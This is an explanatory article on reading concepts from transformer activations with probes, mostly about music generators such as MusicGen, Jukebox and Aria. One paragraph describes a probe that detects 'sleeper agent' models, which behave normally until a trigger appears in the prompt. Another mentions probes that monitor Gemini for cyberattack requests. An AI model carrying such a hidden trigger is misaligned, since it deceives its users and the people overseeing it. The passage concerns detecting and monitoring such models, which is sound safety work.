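# Reading Concepts from Transformer Activations: Linear Probes, Small Feed-Forward Probes, Mean Pooling and Last-Token Readout

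## What a probe reads from a transformer

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger neural network. The larger network is already trained, and its weights stay fixed ("frozen"). Using many labeled inputs, the probe learns to predict a label such as "this melody is in the Dorian mode" or "this message is rude" from the numbers the network computes while processing each input. If the probe then predicts well on inputs outside its training set, these numbers contain information about the label.

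Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a simple classifier to every layer of several image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers measuring the temperature at many places at once. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to two earlier studies from 2015, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

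People use probes to study models, monitor them in use and steer their output. *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) used probes to test whether music generators represent chords, scales and tempo. For monitoring, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own computation, and the best probes matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes. For steering, a probe can supply a vector that is added to the activations to change the output. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2025) did this with musical notes. As the steering strength increased,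 the share of generated clips that a separate probe assigned to the target note rose from 0.23 to 0.82, compared with 0.083 for guessing.

### Tokens, layers and causal attention

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and many music generators. A transformer operates on a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, such as words and pieces of words in a language model or codes for short slices of sound in a music model. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector per token position. Every probe reads from these output vectors, which are called activations or hidden states.

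Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a standard layer as two additions. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing h for the activations that enter the layer:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights that sum to one over the positions available to it, then adds the weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions to the activation. The MLP step is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Since both steps only add to the activation, its value after any layer equals the original token vector plus the outputs of both steps in every layer so far.

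Models that generate text or music one step at a time use causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Suppose a clip plays an ascending scale from C. C Ionian (the ordinary major scale) and C Lydian share their first three notes and differ at the fourth. Activations from the first three notes cannot distinguish the two scales at any layer, because those positions cannot draw on the fourth note. The usual reason for reading only the final position is that no other position can draw on the whole clip.

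### One clip in MusicGen

*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) introduced MusicGen, a transformer that generates music from a text description. Wei and colleagues ran it on clips from SynTheory, their synthetic dataset in which each clip illustrates one labelled concept of Western music theory. Following a single clip through the model shows what a probe receives as input.

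The clip is four seconds of mono audio at 32,000 samples per second, or 128,000 numbers. EnCodec, a neural audio compressor, turns every 640 samples into one frame, which gives 200 frames of 20 milliseconds each. (At 120 beats per minute, one beat spans 25 frames.) EnCodec describes each frame with four codes, each an index into its own codebook of 2,048 entries. The first code gives a rough approximation of the sound, and each further code corrects some of the remaining error. MusicGen looks up a vector for each code and sums the four to get one vector per position.

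The match between positions and moments of sound is close but not exact. Copet and colleagues trained MusicGen on staggered codes, so each position combines the first code of its own frame with the second code of the previous frame, the third code from two frames back, and the fourth from three frames back. The transformer can't use later positions, but the EnCodec compressor is non-causal, so a code can reflect a little of the sound that follows it.

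The 200 vectors then pass through the 48 layers of the large version of MusicGen, whose activations have 2,048 coordinates. (This equals the codebook size only by coincidence.) Each layer yields a table of 200 rows and 2,048 columns, or 409,600 numbers. Together, the layers yield nearly 20 million numbers, over 150 times the number of audio samples they came from.

### From a table to one prediction

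The label describes the whole clip, such as its scale, chord type or tempo. An ordinary classifier needs a fixed number of inputs because it has a fixed number of weights, but the number of rows grows with the length of the audio or text. A ten-second clip would give 500 rows, and a text prompt may have a dozen tokens or many thousands.

All SynTheory clips have the same length, so one could flatten the whole table into a single list. The probe would then have 409,600 inputs and need about 2.9 million weights to separate seven scales, while SynTheory has only 15,456 scale clips. A probe with so many more weights than examples can fit its training clips almost regardless of what the activations contain. Each weight would also apply to one particular moment, so if the same melody started a tenth of a second later, its activations would be multiplied by different weights. Alain and Bengio had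 the same problem of size with images, where some early layers produced millions of numbers and a single probe took up gigabytes. They kept a fixed random subset of the numbers in one network and pooled over the image area in another.

Training a probe therefore requires choosing a layer, a way to reduce many positions to one input, and a classifier. The two most common reductions are mean pooling and last-token readout. Mean pooling averages the activations over all token positions, which turns the 200 × 2,048 table into one vector of 2,048 numbers. Last-token readout keeps the activation at the final position and discards the other 199. Agarwal (2026) observes in *PoolBench* that published work on steering usually uses one of these two without testing an alternative.

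A linear probe scores each class with a weighted sum of the coordinates of its input vector h, plus a constant. In Alain and Bengio's notation, its output is softmax(Wh + b), where softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A feed-forward probe, also called an MLP or FFN probe, first passes the vector through one small non-linear layer, so it can detect combinations of coordinates that no weighted sum captures. Wei and colleagues used 512 units in that layer.

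### How to score a probe

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. It is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without seeing the input. With balanced classes, chance is one divided by the number of classes, so it is 0.25 for SynTheory's four chord types, 0.143 for its seven scales, 0.083 for its twelve notes and 0.053 for its nineteen chord progressions. An accuracy of 0.30 is barely better than chance on chord types but nearly six times chance on progressions. With unbalanced classes, the fair comparison is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

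For a yes-or-no concept, many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two rude messages score 0.9 and 0.6, and two polite ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The rude message scores higher in three of the four rude-polite pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on the threshold between yes and no, which makes it convenient for comparing probes. However, a deployed monitor still needs a threshold, and a poor one can make a probe that ranks well classify badly.

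Because tempo is a number, Wei and colleagues report R² for it instead of accuracy. R² is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared errors to the squared errors of always guessing the average tempo. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. An overall average across SynTheory's seven concepts mixes six accuracies with one R², so small differences in it should be interpreted with some caution.

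### Present, easy to read, and used

When a probe scores well, saying that the model "knows" the concept can mean at least three things: the information is present in the activations, it is easy to read from them, or the model uses it to produce its output.

The weakest claim is that information is present, meaning that some procedure, however elaborate, could recover it. The original waveform already contains the scale in this sense, and processing can only preserve or lose that information, by the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does. The inequality applies to a layer's whole table, but a single row can gain information from other rows through attention.

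Deeper layers are worth probing because they can make information easier for a linear classifier to read, even though they receive no new information about the input. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, shown as an image and as a printout of the file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only from the image. Their measurements on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, are consistent with this. The error of a linear probe fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last.

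How easily information can be read from activations depends on the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, objected to the thermometer comparison for this reason and likened probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. A strong probe can score highly partly by memorising. A low score does not show that the information is missing, and Barez and colleagues list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing.

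Testing whether the model uses the information requires a causal intervention. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into thousands of candidate features and ranked them by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped about 1 per cent. So a good part of what the probe relied on had little to do with the model's answer. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an image model trained to count objects in which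 some middle-layer activations influenced the count even though a linear probe could barely read the count from them.

Whether the model must use the direction a probe reads depends on the probe's purpose. A monitor needs only a signal that it can read reliably. Barez and colleagues describe a detector, from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), for "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector projects the final token's activation onto a single direction and reaches an AUROC above 0.99. It would be just as useful if the model ignored that direction. Steering, however, works only if the direction affects the output, and a probe's score alone cannot guarantee this.

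The choice of readout affects how easily a probe can read a concept from a model's activations. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (Datta, Shatabda and Rahman, 2026) found that models trained on DNA held some local signals in their token-level activations that a probe could not always recover after pooling. In music the choice can matter even more. On SynTheory's scales, Zhao and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.956 with mean pooling and 0.546 with last-token readout, using the same kind of probe on the same frozen MusicGen model. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the concept or the readout missed it.

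## Preparing labelled examples and choosing the layer

A probe's score depends on its labelled examples as well as its readout. If every minor-key clip in a dataset were slow and every major-key clip fast, a probe could classify the mode perfectly from tempo alone. Recorded music is full of such correlations, and its labels are often imprecise. Wei and colleagues point out that 68.7 per cent of the samples in SheetSage, a dataset with expert annotations of melody and harmony, needed more precise alignment in time. They built SynTheory from synthesised clips to avoid both problems. They modelled it on ear training, in which music students first learn to recognise an interval or a chord on its own and only later in a real piece.

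### How SynTheory isolates a concept

SynTheory consists of seven datasets, one per concept. Five are tonal and two are rhythmic.

| Concept | Classes | Chance | What else varies | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 12 | 0.083 | 9 octaves, 92 instruments | 9,936 |
| Intervals | 12 | 0.083 | 12 root notes, 92 instruments, 3 play styles | 39,744 |
| Scales | 7 | 0.143 | 12 root notes, 92 instruments, 2 directions | 15,456 |
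| Chords | 4 | 0.25 | 12 root notes, 92 instruments, 3 inversions | 13,248 |
| Chord progressions | 19 | 0.053 | 12 keys, 92 instruments | 20,976 |
| Time signatures | 8 | 0.125 | 5 click sounds, 3 reverb levels, 10 start times | 1,200 |
| Tempo | 161 speeds, as a number | R² of 0 | 5 click sounds, 5 start times | 4,025 |

The number of clips in each row is the product of the number of options for each feature. For scales, 7 scales × 12 root notes × 92 instruments × 2 directions (ascending or descending) gives 15,456 clips. Every scale appears equally often with every root, instrument and direction, so none of these features predicts the scale. Wei and colleagues hold most other features constant. Notes, chords and progressions are all in quarter notes at 120 beats per minute, scales and chords stay close to middle C, and the rhythmic clips contain only metronome-like percussion.

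Some of the variation makes the task harder. Wei and colleagues added reverb to the time-signature examples because they found that it made time signatures harder to probe. Varying the start times keeps the beats from always falling at the same moments in a clip. Scales are difficult because two of them can contain the same seven notes, as C Ionian and D Dorian do, so a probe must also recover which note is the root. Several of the progressions contain the same chords in different orders, so they also test mean pooling.

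Wei and colleagues use 70 per cent of the clips for training, 15 per cent for validation and 15 per cent for testing. They fit the probe's weights on the training clips, use the validation clips to choose between versions of the probe, and compute the final score on the test clips. What the score measures depends on how similar the test clips are to the training clips. The scale dataset has only 168 different melodies (7 × 12 × 2), each played on 92 instruments. A random split would put about 64 of each melody's 92 versions in the training set, so the test would mostly measure whether the probe recognises a familiar melody on another instrument.

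Wei and colleagues use a stricter split for tempo. The training set contains the middle 70 per cent of speeds, roughly 74 to 186 beats per minute. They shuffle the slowest 15 per cent and the fastest 15 per cent together, then divide them between validation and test. To score well, the probe has to extrapolate to speeds slower and faster than any in the training set.

### Scores for Jukebox and MusicGen

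Wei and colleagues probed three sizes of MusicGen and an older music generator, Jukebox. Jukebox has 72 layers and 4,800 coordinates per activation. The small MusicGen has 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates, and the medium has 1,536 coordinates and as many layers as the large. For each clip they averaged the activations over time, and for each concept they kept the layer whose feed-forward probe performed best. They ran the same test on the output of EnCodec, MusicGen's audio compressor, and on features that audio engineers designed by hand.

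| Concept | Jukebox | MusicGen small | MusicGen medium | MusicGen large | EnCodec | Chroma | Hand-made features combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.866 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| Intervals | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.820 | 0.997 |
| Scales | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.383 | 0.989 | 0.972 |
| Chords | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.879 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
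| Chord progressions | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.868 |
| Tempo (R²) | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.847 | 0.947 |
| Time signatures | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.883 | 0.905 | 0.677 | 0.672 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.914 | 0.929 | 0.701 | 0.878 | 0.936 |

All four transformers score far above chance on every concept. Surprisingly, the small MusicGen beats the two larger ones, although larger versions generate better music by Copet and colleagues' measures. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small model may encode music theory more efficiently. Another possibility is that the probe suited it better, since they used one fixed set of probe settings for every size. MusicGen does relatively badly on single notes, which Wei and colleagues attribute tentatively to the rarity of isolated notes in real music. (A few of the note clips are also silent, because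 the synthesiser cannot play some instruments at extreme pitches.)

The time signature test set has only 180 clips, so small differences in this table mean little for that task. The small model's lead over the large one, 0.911 to 0.905, is a difference of one clip.

The tempo scores look closer to perfect than they are. All the test tempos are very slow or very fast, so always guessing the average would be off by almost 70 beats per minute, and R² measures the probe's error relative to that baseline. An R² of 0.965 corresponds to a typical error of about 13 beats per minute, and Jukebox's 0.993 to about 6. If the test tempos were spread evenly across the range, the same error of 13 would give an R² of only about 0.92.

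### A baseline without a music model

The combined hand-made features, in the last column of the table, average 0.936, slightly above MusicGen large at 0.929. Because these features come from fixed formulas with no trained network, their score limits what one can conclude from the other columns.

One of these features, chroma, measures the energy in each of the twelve pitch classes (all Cs together, all C sharps together, and so on) at each moment. Wei and colleagues take these twelve numbers, their changes from one moment to the next, and the changes in those changes. The mean and standard deviation of each over time give 72 numbers per clip. A probe using these 72 numbers identifies scales with an accuracy of 0.989, higher than with any of the four transformers. A probe using a mel spectrogram, which measures energy in frequency bands spaced roughly to match human pitch perception, reaches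 0.995 on intervals.

A probe could therefore score high on scales by computing the scale itself from activations that preserve which pitches sounded and when, even if MusicGen never computed the concept of a scale. The concepts on which a model beats the hand-made features are more informative. MusicGen large beats them on progressions (0.901 against 0.868), time signatures (0.905 against 0.833) and tempo. Jukebox beats them on everything except intervals, and leads by more than ten points on progressions.

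The comparison is not perfectly even. Wei and colleagues searched 216 combinations of probe settings for the hand-made features, while for the transformers they fixed the probe settings and chose among 24 to 72 layers. The hand-made features also include standard deviations and changes over time, whereas the transformer activations were only averaged. Some of MusicGen's deficit may therefore come from its readout.

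The EnCodec column lets us compare MusicGen's transformer with the compressor that supplies its input. On scales, accuracy rises from 0.383 with EnCodec to 0.905 with the large transformer, and on progressions from 0.330 to 0.901. The transformer seems to make these concepts much easier to read, although chroma features, computed with a simple formula, do the same for scales. For intervals and tempo, EnCodec's output is nearly as good as the transformer's.

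On recorded music, hand-made features fall much further behind. In *Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval*, Castellon, Donahue and Liang (2021) developed the probing method that Wei and colleagues adopted, and tested Jukebox on tagging songs, classifying genre, detecting key and predicting emotional response. Jukebox averaged 69.9 out of 100, and chroma averaged 38.7. But chroma came fairly close on key detection, scoring 56.5 against Jukebox's 66.7, while three neural networks trained on other objectives scored below 15. MFCCs, hand-made features that summarise the overall shape of the sound spectrum, also scored below 15 on key, so a baseline has to suit the concept to be a serious test.

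SynTheory isolates each concept, which removes misleading correlations but also makes many concepts easy to compute with a formula. Wei and colleagues recommend harder tests that combine concepts, such as identifying both the progression and the tempo in clips where both vary.

### Choosing a layer on validation data

The standard way to choose a layer is to train a separate probe on each one, compare their scores on the validation clips, and run only the best-scoring one on the test clips. Zhao and colleagues train each layer's probe for 15 rounds and also use validation scores to choose which round's version to keep.

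Choosing the layer on the test clips would inflate the reported accuracy, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually above that layer's true accuracy. Suppose that all 48 layers have a true accuracy of 0.90 and the test set has 180 clips. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 0.022, and the highest of 48 independent measurements would average about 0.95. The inflation would be smaller for real layers, which are tested on the same clips and have similar activations, and smaller still on SynTheory's larger datasets. Wei and colleagues write that they select the layer with the highest probing score, but do not specify which clips that score comes from.

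On SynTheory, deeper layers generally score higher, with a slight decline near the end. In the two larger MusicGen models, the average score drops steeply over the initial layers, then climbs gradually. The small model scores well at every depth, so choosing the wrong layer would lower the score less there.

Castellon and colleagues found that performance peaked nearer the middle of Jukebox, so they used layer 36 of 72 for all four of their tasks. More elaborate selection, including choosing a set of layers for each task, did no better. Stopping at layer 36 also makes it possible to use an ordinary graphics card with 12 GB of memory, which is too small for the whole model.

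But the best layer depends on the concept. Grafinger, Widmer and Schlüter (2026), in *Music Similarity Estimation from Jukebox Embeddings*, tested all 72 layers for finding similar songs. Layer 36 was best on a collection of mixed genres, and layer 42 was best on ballroom dances, which differ mainly in rhythm and tempo. Earlier studies used layer 53 to transcribe melodies and track beats.

*What Makes a Good Layer?* (Kanatas, Kong et al., 2026) compared layers across 12 music models and 15 tasks. Five of the models, including all three sizes of MusicGen, generate music one step at a time. In these five, performance peaked at intermediate depths on most tasks, but towards the deepest layers on tonal tasks such as recognising keys and chords. This fits the other results, because five of SynTheory's seven concepts are tonal, while three of Castellon and colleagues' four tasks are not.

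Kanatas and colleagues also measured how much performance drops without a search for the best layer. In the five step-by-step generators, always using the middle layer lost an average of 3.4 percentage points against the best single layer, always using the final layer lost 6.3, and learning a weighted sum of all layers lost 2.8. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, the losses across all model types were mostly larger, at 8.8 points for the final layer and 5.6 for the weighted sum, probably because the weights are hard to estimate from so little data.

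You can do part of the search for the best layer without labels. For tonal tasks, Kanatas and colleagues ranked layers by how predictably their activations change when a clip moves up or down in pitch. For other tasks, they used measures such as the number of dimensions the activations effectively occupy. Training probes on only the three top-ranked layers came within 0.4 points of the best layer on average. However, they picked the measure for each family of tasks after seeing which worked best, so the gap on a new task is likely to be somewhat larger.

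### Mode and key in Aria

The same choices arise with models that process written notes instead of audio like SynTheory's synthetic clips. One example is Aria, a transformer with about 650 million parameters that generates piano music as a sequence of notes. Its design is based on Meta's LLaMA language models. In *Scaling Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Symbolic Piano Performance*, Bradshaw, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 60,000 hours of piano recordings that software had transcribed into notes.

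Aria represents each piano note with three tokens. The first gives the instrument, pitch and loudness, the second gives the start time, and the third gives the duration. No tokens mark bars, beats or keys, so the model has to infer the key from the notes.

In *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026) tested whether linear probes could read the harmony of Bach chorales from Aria's activations. They took the activation at the last token of each bar, which gave 3,176 training examples. That token is normally the duration of the last note to begin in the bar. Causal attention lets its activation include information from the whole bar.

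One set of probes predicted whether a chorale was in a major or minor mode, and another predicted its exact key. For mode, accuracy rose from about 50 per cent in the early layers to a peak of 82.1 per cent around layers 8 and 9, then declined slightly. Key accuracy stayed low through the middle layers, rose sharply around layer 10 and reached 65.5 per cent by layer 15. Using only layer 8 or 9 would have missed most of the information about key.

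Silberschein and colleagues interpret this as a progression from a broad category to a specific tonal centre. They compare the scores with chance levels of 50 per cent for mode and 5.6 per cent for key, since 18 of the 24 keys occur in the chorales. They caution that the classes may be unbalanced, in which case always guessing the most common mode or key would beat those levels.

Another weakness of the labels is that each bar carries the key of the whole chorale, although Bach's chorales often move briefly into other keys. If a chorale in C major passes through G major, a probe that correctly recognises G major in those bars is marked wrong. Silberschein and colleagues also report no hand-made baseline. A simple one would count how often each pitch class had occurred so far, and the chroma results suggest that it could do quite well.

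### How grouping labels changes the score

In many of its errors, the key probe confused relative keys, such as C major and A minor, which use the same basic set of seven notes but have different home notes. It was better at separating parallel keys, such as C major and C minor, which have the same home note but different sets of notes.

Silberschein and colleagues then trained new probes on grouped labels. Merging relative keys reduced the 18 classes to 9 and raised peak accuracy from 65.5 to 83.4 per cent. Merging parallel keys reduced them to 12 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 65.3 per cent. The model and the bars were the same in all three tests, so the 18-point gain came from the choice of labels.

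Some of this gain comes automatically from merging classes. If the probe's predictions stay fixed, correct answers remain correct, and confusions between merged classes become correct too. Relative grouping could also help more because it merges nine pairs of keys, while parallel grouping merges only six. But having fewer classes cannot by itself explain the results, because parallel grouping also reduces the number of classes and did not help.

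The three accuracies are roughly consistent. If a probe finds the right key signature 83.4 per cent of the time and the exact key 65.5 per cent of the time, it chooses correctly between the two relative keys in about 79 per cent of the cases where it has the right signature, close to the separate mode probe's 82.1 per cent. This is only a rough check, because the scores come from different probes and possibly different layers. Identifying a key's set of notes seems to be easier than deciding which of them is the home note.

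The scoring rule can have a similar effect. The key score that Castellon and colleagues used gives partial credit for reasonable mistakes, such as answering with the relative minor of a major key. Jukebox's 66.7 on that scale therefore isn't comparable with Aria's 65.5 per cent, which counts only exact matches.

### Swapping an activation at a cadence

Silberschein and colleagues tested whether Aria uses harmonic information at the last position by using cadences, the chord sequences that close a musical phrase. They selected places where the chord on the fifth note of the scale (V) resolves to the home chord (I in major, i in minor), cut each chorale off just before the resolution, and let Aria continue.

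They then made a second version of each prompt by lowering one note of the V chord by a semitone. In C major, this changes G–B–D to G–B♭–D. In the major chorales, the edit reduced the share of continuations that resolved to the home chord from 87.5 to 51.4 per cent.

Next they ran the original prompt but, one layer at a time, replaced the activation at its last token with the corresponding activation from the edited prompt. They checked whether the first generated note belonged to the chord that followed the edited prompt or the one that followed the original, ignoring notes that fitted both or neither. The swap made little difference in layers 0 to 5, but its effect grew from around layer 6 onward.

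Part of that growth is inevitable because Aria predicts its next token from the last position's activation after the final layer, so a swap there must reproduce the edited prompt's prediction. The effect's onset around layer 6, close to where mode becomes readable, is more informative. After a swap in an earlier layer, the last position can still get information about the original chord from the other positions, which the swap leaves unchanged.

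Silberschein and colleagues also used the probes to steer Aria. They subtracted the probe's weights for one key from its weights for another, scaled the difference, and added it to the activations. Without steering, 81 per cent of the major cadences resolved to the home chord. Steering towards the parallel minor made 57 per cent resolve to that key's home chord, and steering towards the relative minor made 32 per cent do so. The steered figures are for the strength that had the largest effect among those they tried. Fewer than 3 per cent of the steered continuations had malformed notes.

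Steering with the mode probe also made the usual resolution less common, but the continuations were spread over many other chords. So although the mode probe was more accurate, the key probe gave better control over the music. Key steering worked best when Silberschein and colleagues added the vector at every token position, though using fewer positions gave broadly similar results. They suggest that Aria represents harmony throughout the sequence.

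## Choosing the probe: linear, small feed-forward or kernel

Silberschein and colleagues read Aria's activations with linear probes. Wei and colleagues used a small feed-forward network on MusicGen, and Zhao and colleagues used a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a type of kernel machine, on the same model. A probe that can combine its inputs in more ways can score higher, but more of its score may then come from computation in the probe rather than in the model.

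### Linear and feed-forward probes

A linear probe for SynTheory's seven scales computes one score per scale:

s = Wh + b

Here h is an activation with 2,048 coordinates, W is a 7 × 2,048 matrix of weights and b holds seven constants, so the probe has 14,343 parameters. The boundary between two scales, where their scores are equal, is always a flat surface in activation space.

The feed-forward probe that Wei and colleagues used puts a layer of 512 hidden units in between:

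s = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the two layers would be equivalent to a single table of weights, and the probe would be linear. The first layer has 2,048 × 512 + 512 = 1,049,088 parameters and the second has 512 × 7 + 7 = 3,591, for a total of 1,052,679, about 73 times as many as the linear probe.

Both probes can use cross-entropy as the training loss. This is the average of −log p over the training clips, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct scale. Guessing evenly among seven scales gives a loss of 1.95, and assigning the correct scale a probability of 0.9 every time gives 0.11. For tempo, Wei and colleagues minimised the squared error instead. They trained in batches of 64 clips with dropout, which sets a random half of the values in the network to zero at each step to discourage memorising.

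The linear probe's loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. The feed-forward probe has no such guarantee, and two training runs can reach different solutions.

Seventy per cent of the scale clips, about 10,800, are used for training, which gives the linear probe 1.3 parameters per clip and the feed-forward probe 97. A classical counting result shows that a linear classifier on 2,048 inputs can fit about half of all possible yes-or-no labellings of 4,098 points in general position, and almost no labellings of much larger sets. The linear probe therefore can't fit arbitrary labels on 10,800 unrelated clips, while the feed-forward probe probably can. But the clips contain only 168 different melodies, so memorising them could be much easier than memorising unrelated clips.

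### How a Recursive Feature Machine works

A kernel machine predicts a label by comparing a new activation with those in its training set. An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed measure of similarity. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the RFM, which learns the measure from the data. The version that Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied to language models uses a Laplace kernel:

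K(x, z) = exp(−d(x, z) / L), where d(x, z) = √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))

The similarity K is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth L. The matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. It starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. **Fit a predictor by kernel ridge regression.** The prediction is f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), a weighted sum of the similarities between x and every training example xᵢ. The weights solve the linear system (K + λI)α = y. Here K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, y holds the labels, and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. For several classes, each label is a row with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.
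2. **Measure what the predictor is sensitive to.** At each training example, compute the gradient gᵢ, which records how much the output would change if each coordinate of the input moved slightly. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ, a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns.
3. **Reweight.** Use this matrix as the new M, so that directions with a large effect on the output count for more in the distance, and return to step 1.

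A two-coordinate example shows why the algorithm averages outer products of gradients. Suppose the output depends only on x₁ − x₂, rising with it at some examples and falling at others. The gradients are then (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a plain average could cancel to zero. Both gradients have the same outer product, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With this matrix as M, the distance between (3, 1) and (5, 3) is zero, so in the next round the predictor treats all points with the same x₁ − x₂ as identical, which scaling the two coordinates separately could not achieve.

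For each layer, Zhao and colleagues try 100 random settings of the bandwidth, the penalty and a few other options. Fitting needs no gradient descent, but the table of similarities grows with the square of the number of examples. For 10,800 clips, it has 117 million entries. On chord progressions, they ran out of graphics memory, so they trained on 700 clips per class.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured the effect of the reweighting on 121 tabular datasets. RFMs averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy, against 83.8 for the same kind of kernel with M left unchanged. In another experiment, they put a small star in the corner of photographs of planes and trucks, white for one class and black for the other. Over successive rounds, the RFM's test accuracy rose from 55.8 to 100 per cent as M concentrated on the star. An RFM probe would exploit a confound in its training labels in the same way.

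The advantage over linear probes is modest on language models. Beaglehole and colleagues compared three probes for detecting hallucinations (made-up or false statements) from the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure is the percentage accuracy at the best single layer.

| Task | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
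| HaluEval, transfer to general text | 82.0 | 78.6 | 71.0 |
| FAVA | 63.9 | 62.6 | 57.8 |
| HaluEval-Wild, six types of query | 70.2 | 68.6 | 67.9 |

The RFM does best on three of the four tasks, but on the last two its lead over linear regression is smaller than the reported uncertainty of three to six points. Its clearest gain is on the second task, where the probes reuse directions learned from question answering.

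Zhao and colleagues chose RFMs partly because the eigenvectors of the final M are perpendicular directions ranked by how much they affect the predictor's output, and the top one can be used as a steering vector. A feed-forward probe does not directly provide this ranking.

### What a linear probe cannot do

The following example is a constructed illustration, not a finding about MusicGen. Number the twelve pitch classes from 0 (C) to 11 (B), and suppose the activation for an interval is the sum of one vector for its root r and another for its upper note u:

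h = a(r) + b(u)

The interval is u − r modulo 12, so the count returns to 0 after 11 and an octave counts as 0. The difference from C (0) to G (7) is 7, a perfect fifth. The difference from A (9) to E (4) is −5, which is also 7 modulo 12.

A linear probe's score for class c is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, so it splits into a part from the root and a part from the upper note, A_c(r) + B_c(u). Across all 144 pairs of notes, each root occurs with every class exactly once, and so does each upper note. The correct class's scores over all the pairs therefore add up to the sum of all the A_c(r) plus the sum of all the B_c(u).

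Next, we add up the scores of the class one step above the correct one over all 144 pairs. Each root and each upper note is again paired with every class exactly once, so the total is the same. If the probe were right on every pair, the correct class would always outscore the shifted class, and its total would be higher. Since the totals are equal, the probe must fail on at least one pair.

A linear probe trained to minimize cross-entropy on balanced data performs at chance, although the activation determines the interval exactly. Every interval class contains each root once and each upper note once, so the average activation is the same for all twelve classes. As a result, the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives each class a probability of 1/12, whatever the activation.

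The difficulty comes from how the notes are encoded. If the activation instead held each note's pitch as a magnitude, such as 60 for middle C and 67 for the G above it, a linear probe could identify all twelve intervals. It could give each interval class c the score c(u − r) − c²/2, where u and r are the two pitches. This score is a weighted sum of the pitches plus a constant, and it is highest when c is the correct interval. For a difference of 7, class 7 scores 24.5 and classes 6 and 8 score 24.

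SynTheory's scales have the same structure as its intervals, with pitch collection and root in place of the two notes. Scales that share a collection, such as C Ionian and D Dorian, differ only in which of its notes is the root. In semitones above the collection's major root, Ionian starts at 0, Dorian at 2, Phrygian at 4, Lydian at 5, Mixolydian at 7, Aeolian at 9 and Locrian at 11. Each scale occurs once with each of the twelve roots and once with each of the twelve collections. If activations encode root and collection as separate added parts, a linear probe's scores for the correct scales therefore have the same total over all 84 combinations as its scores for the next scales in this list, with Ionian following Locrian. The probe then can't be right on every combination, and training leads it to chance, as with the intervals.

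A feed-forward probe can solve both problems with one hidden unit per combination. If the vectors for the notes are independent, one weighted sum can equal 1 when the root is C and 0 otherwise, and another can do the same for an upper note of G. The hidden unit adds the two sums, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 when both notes are present and 0 otherwise. This output raises the score for the perfect fifth class. Intervals need 144 such units and scales need 84, well below the 512 that Wei and colleagues used.

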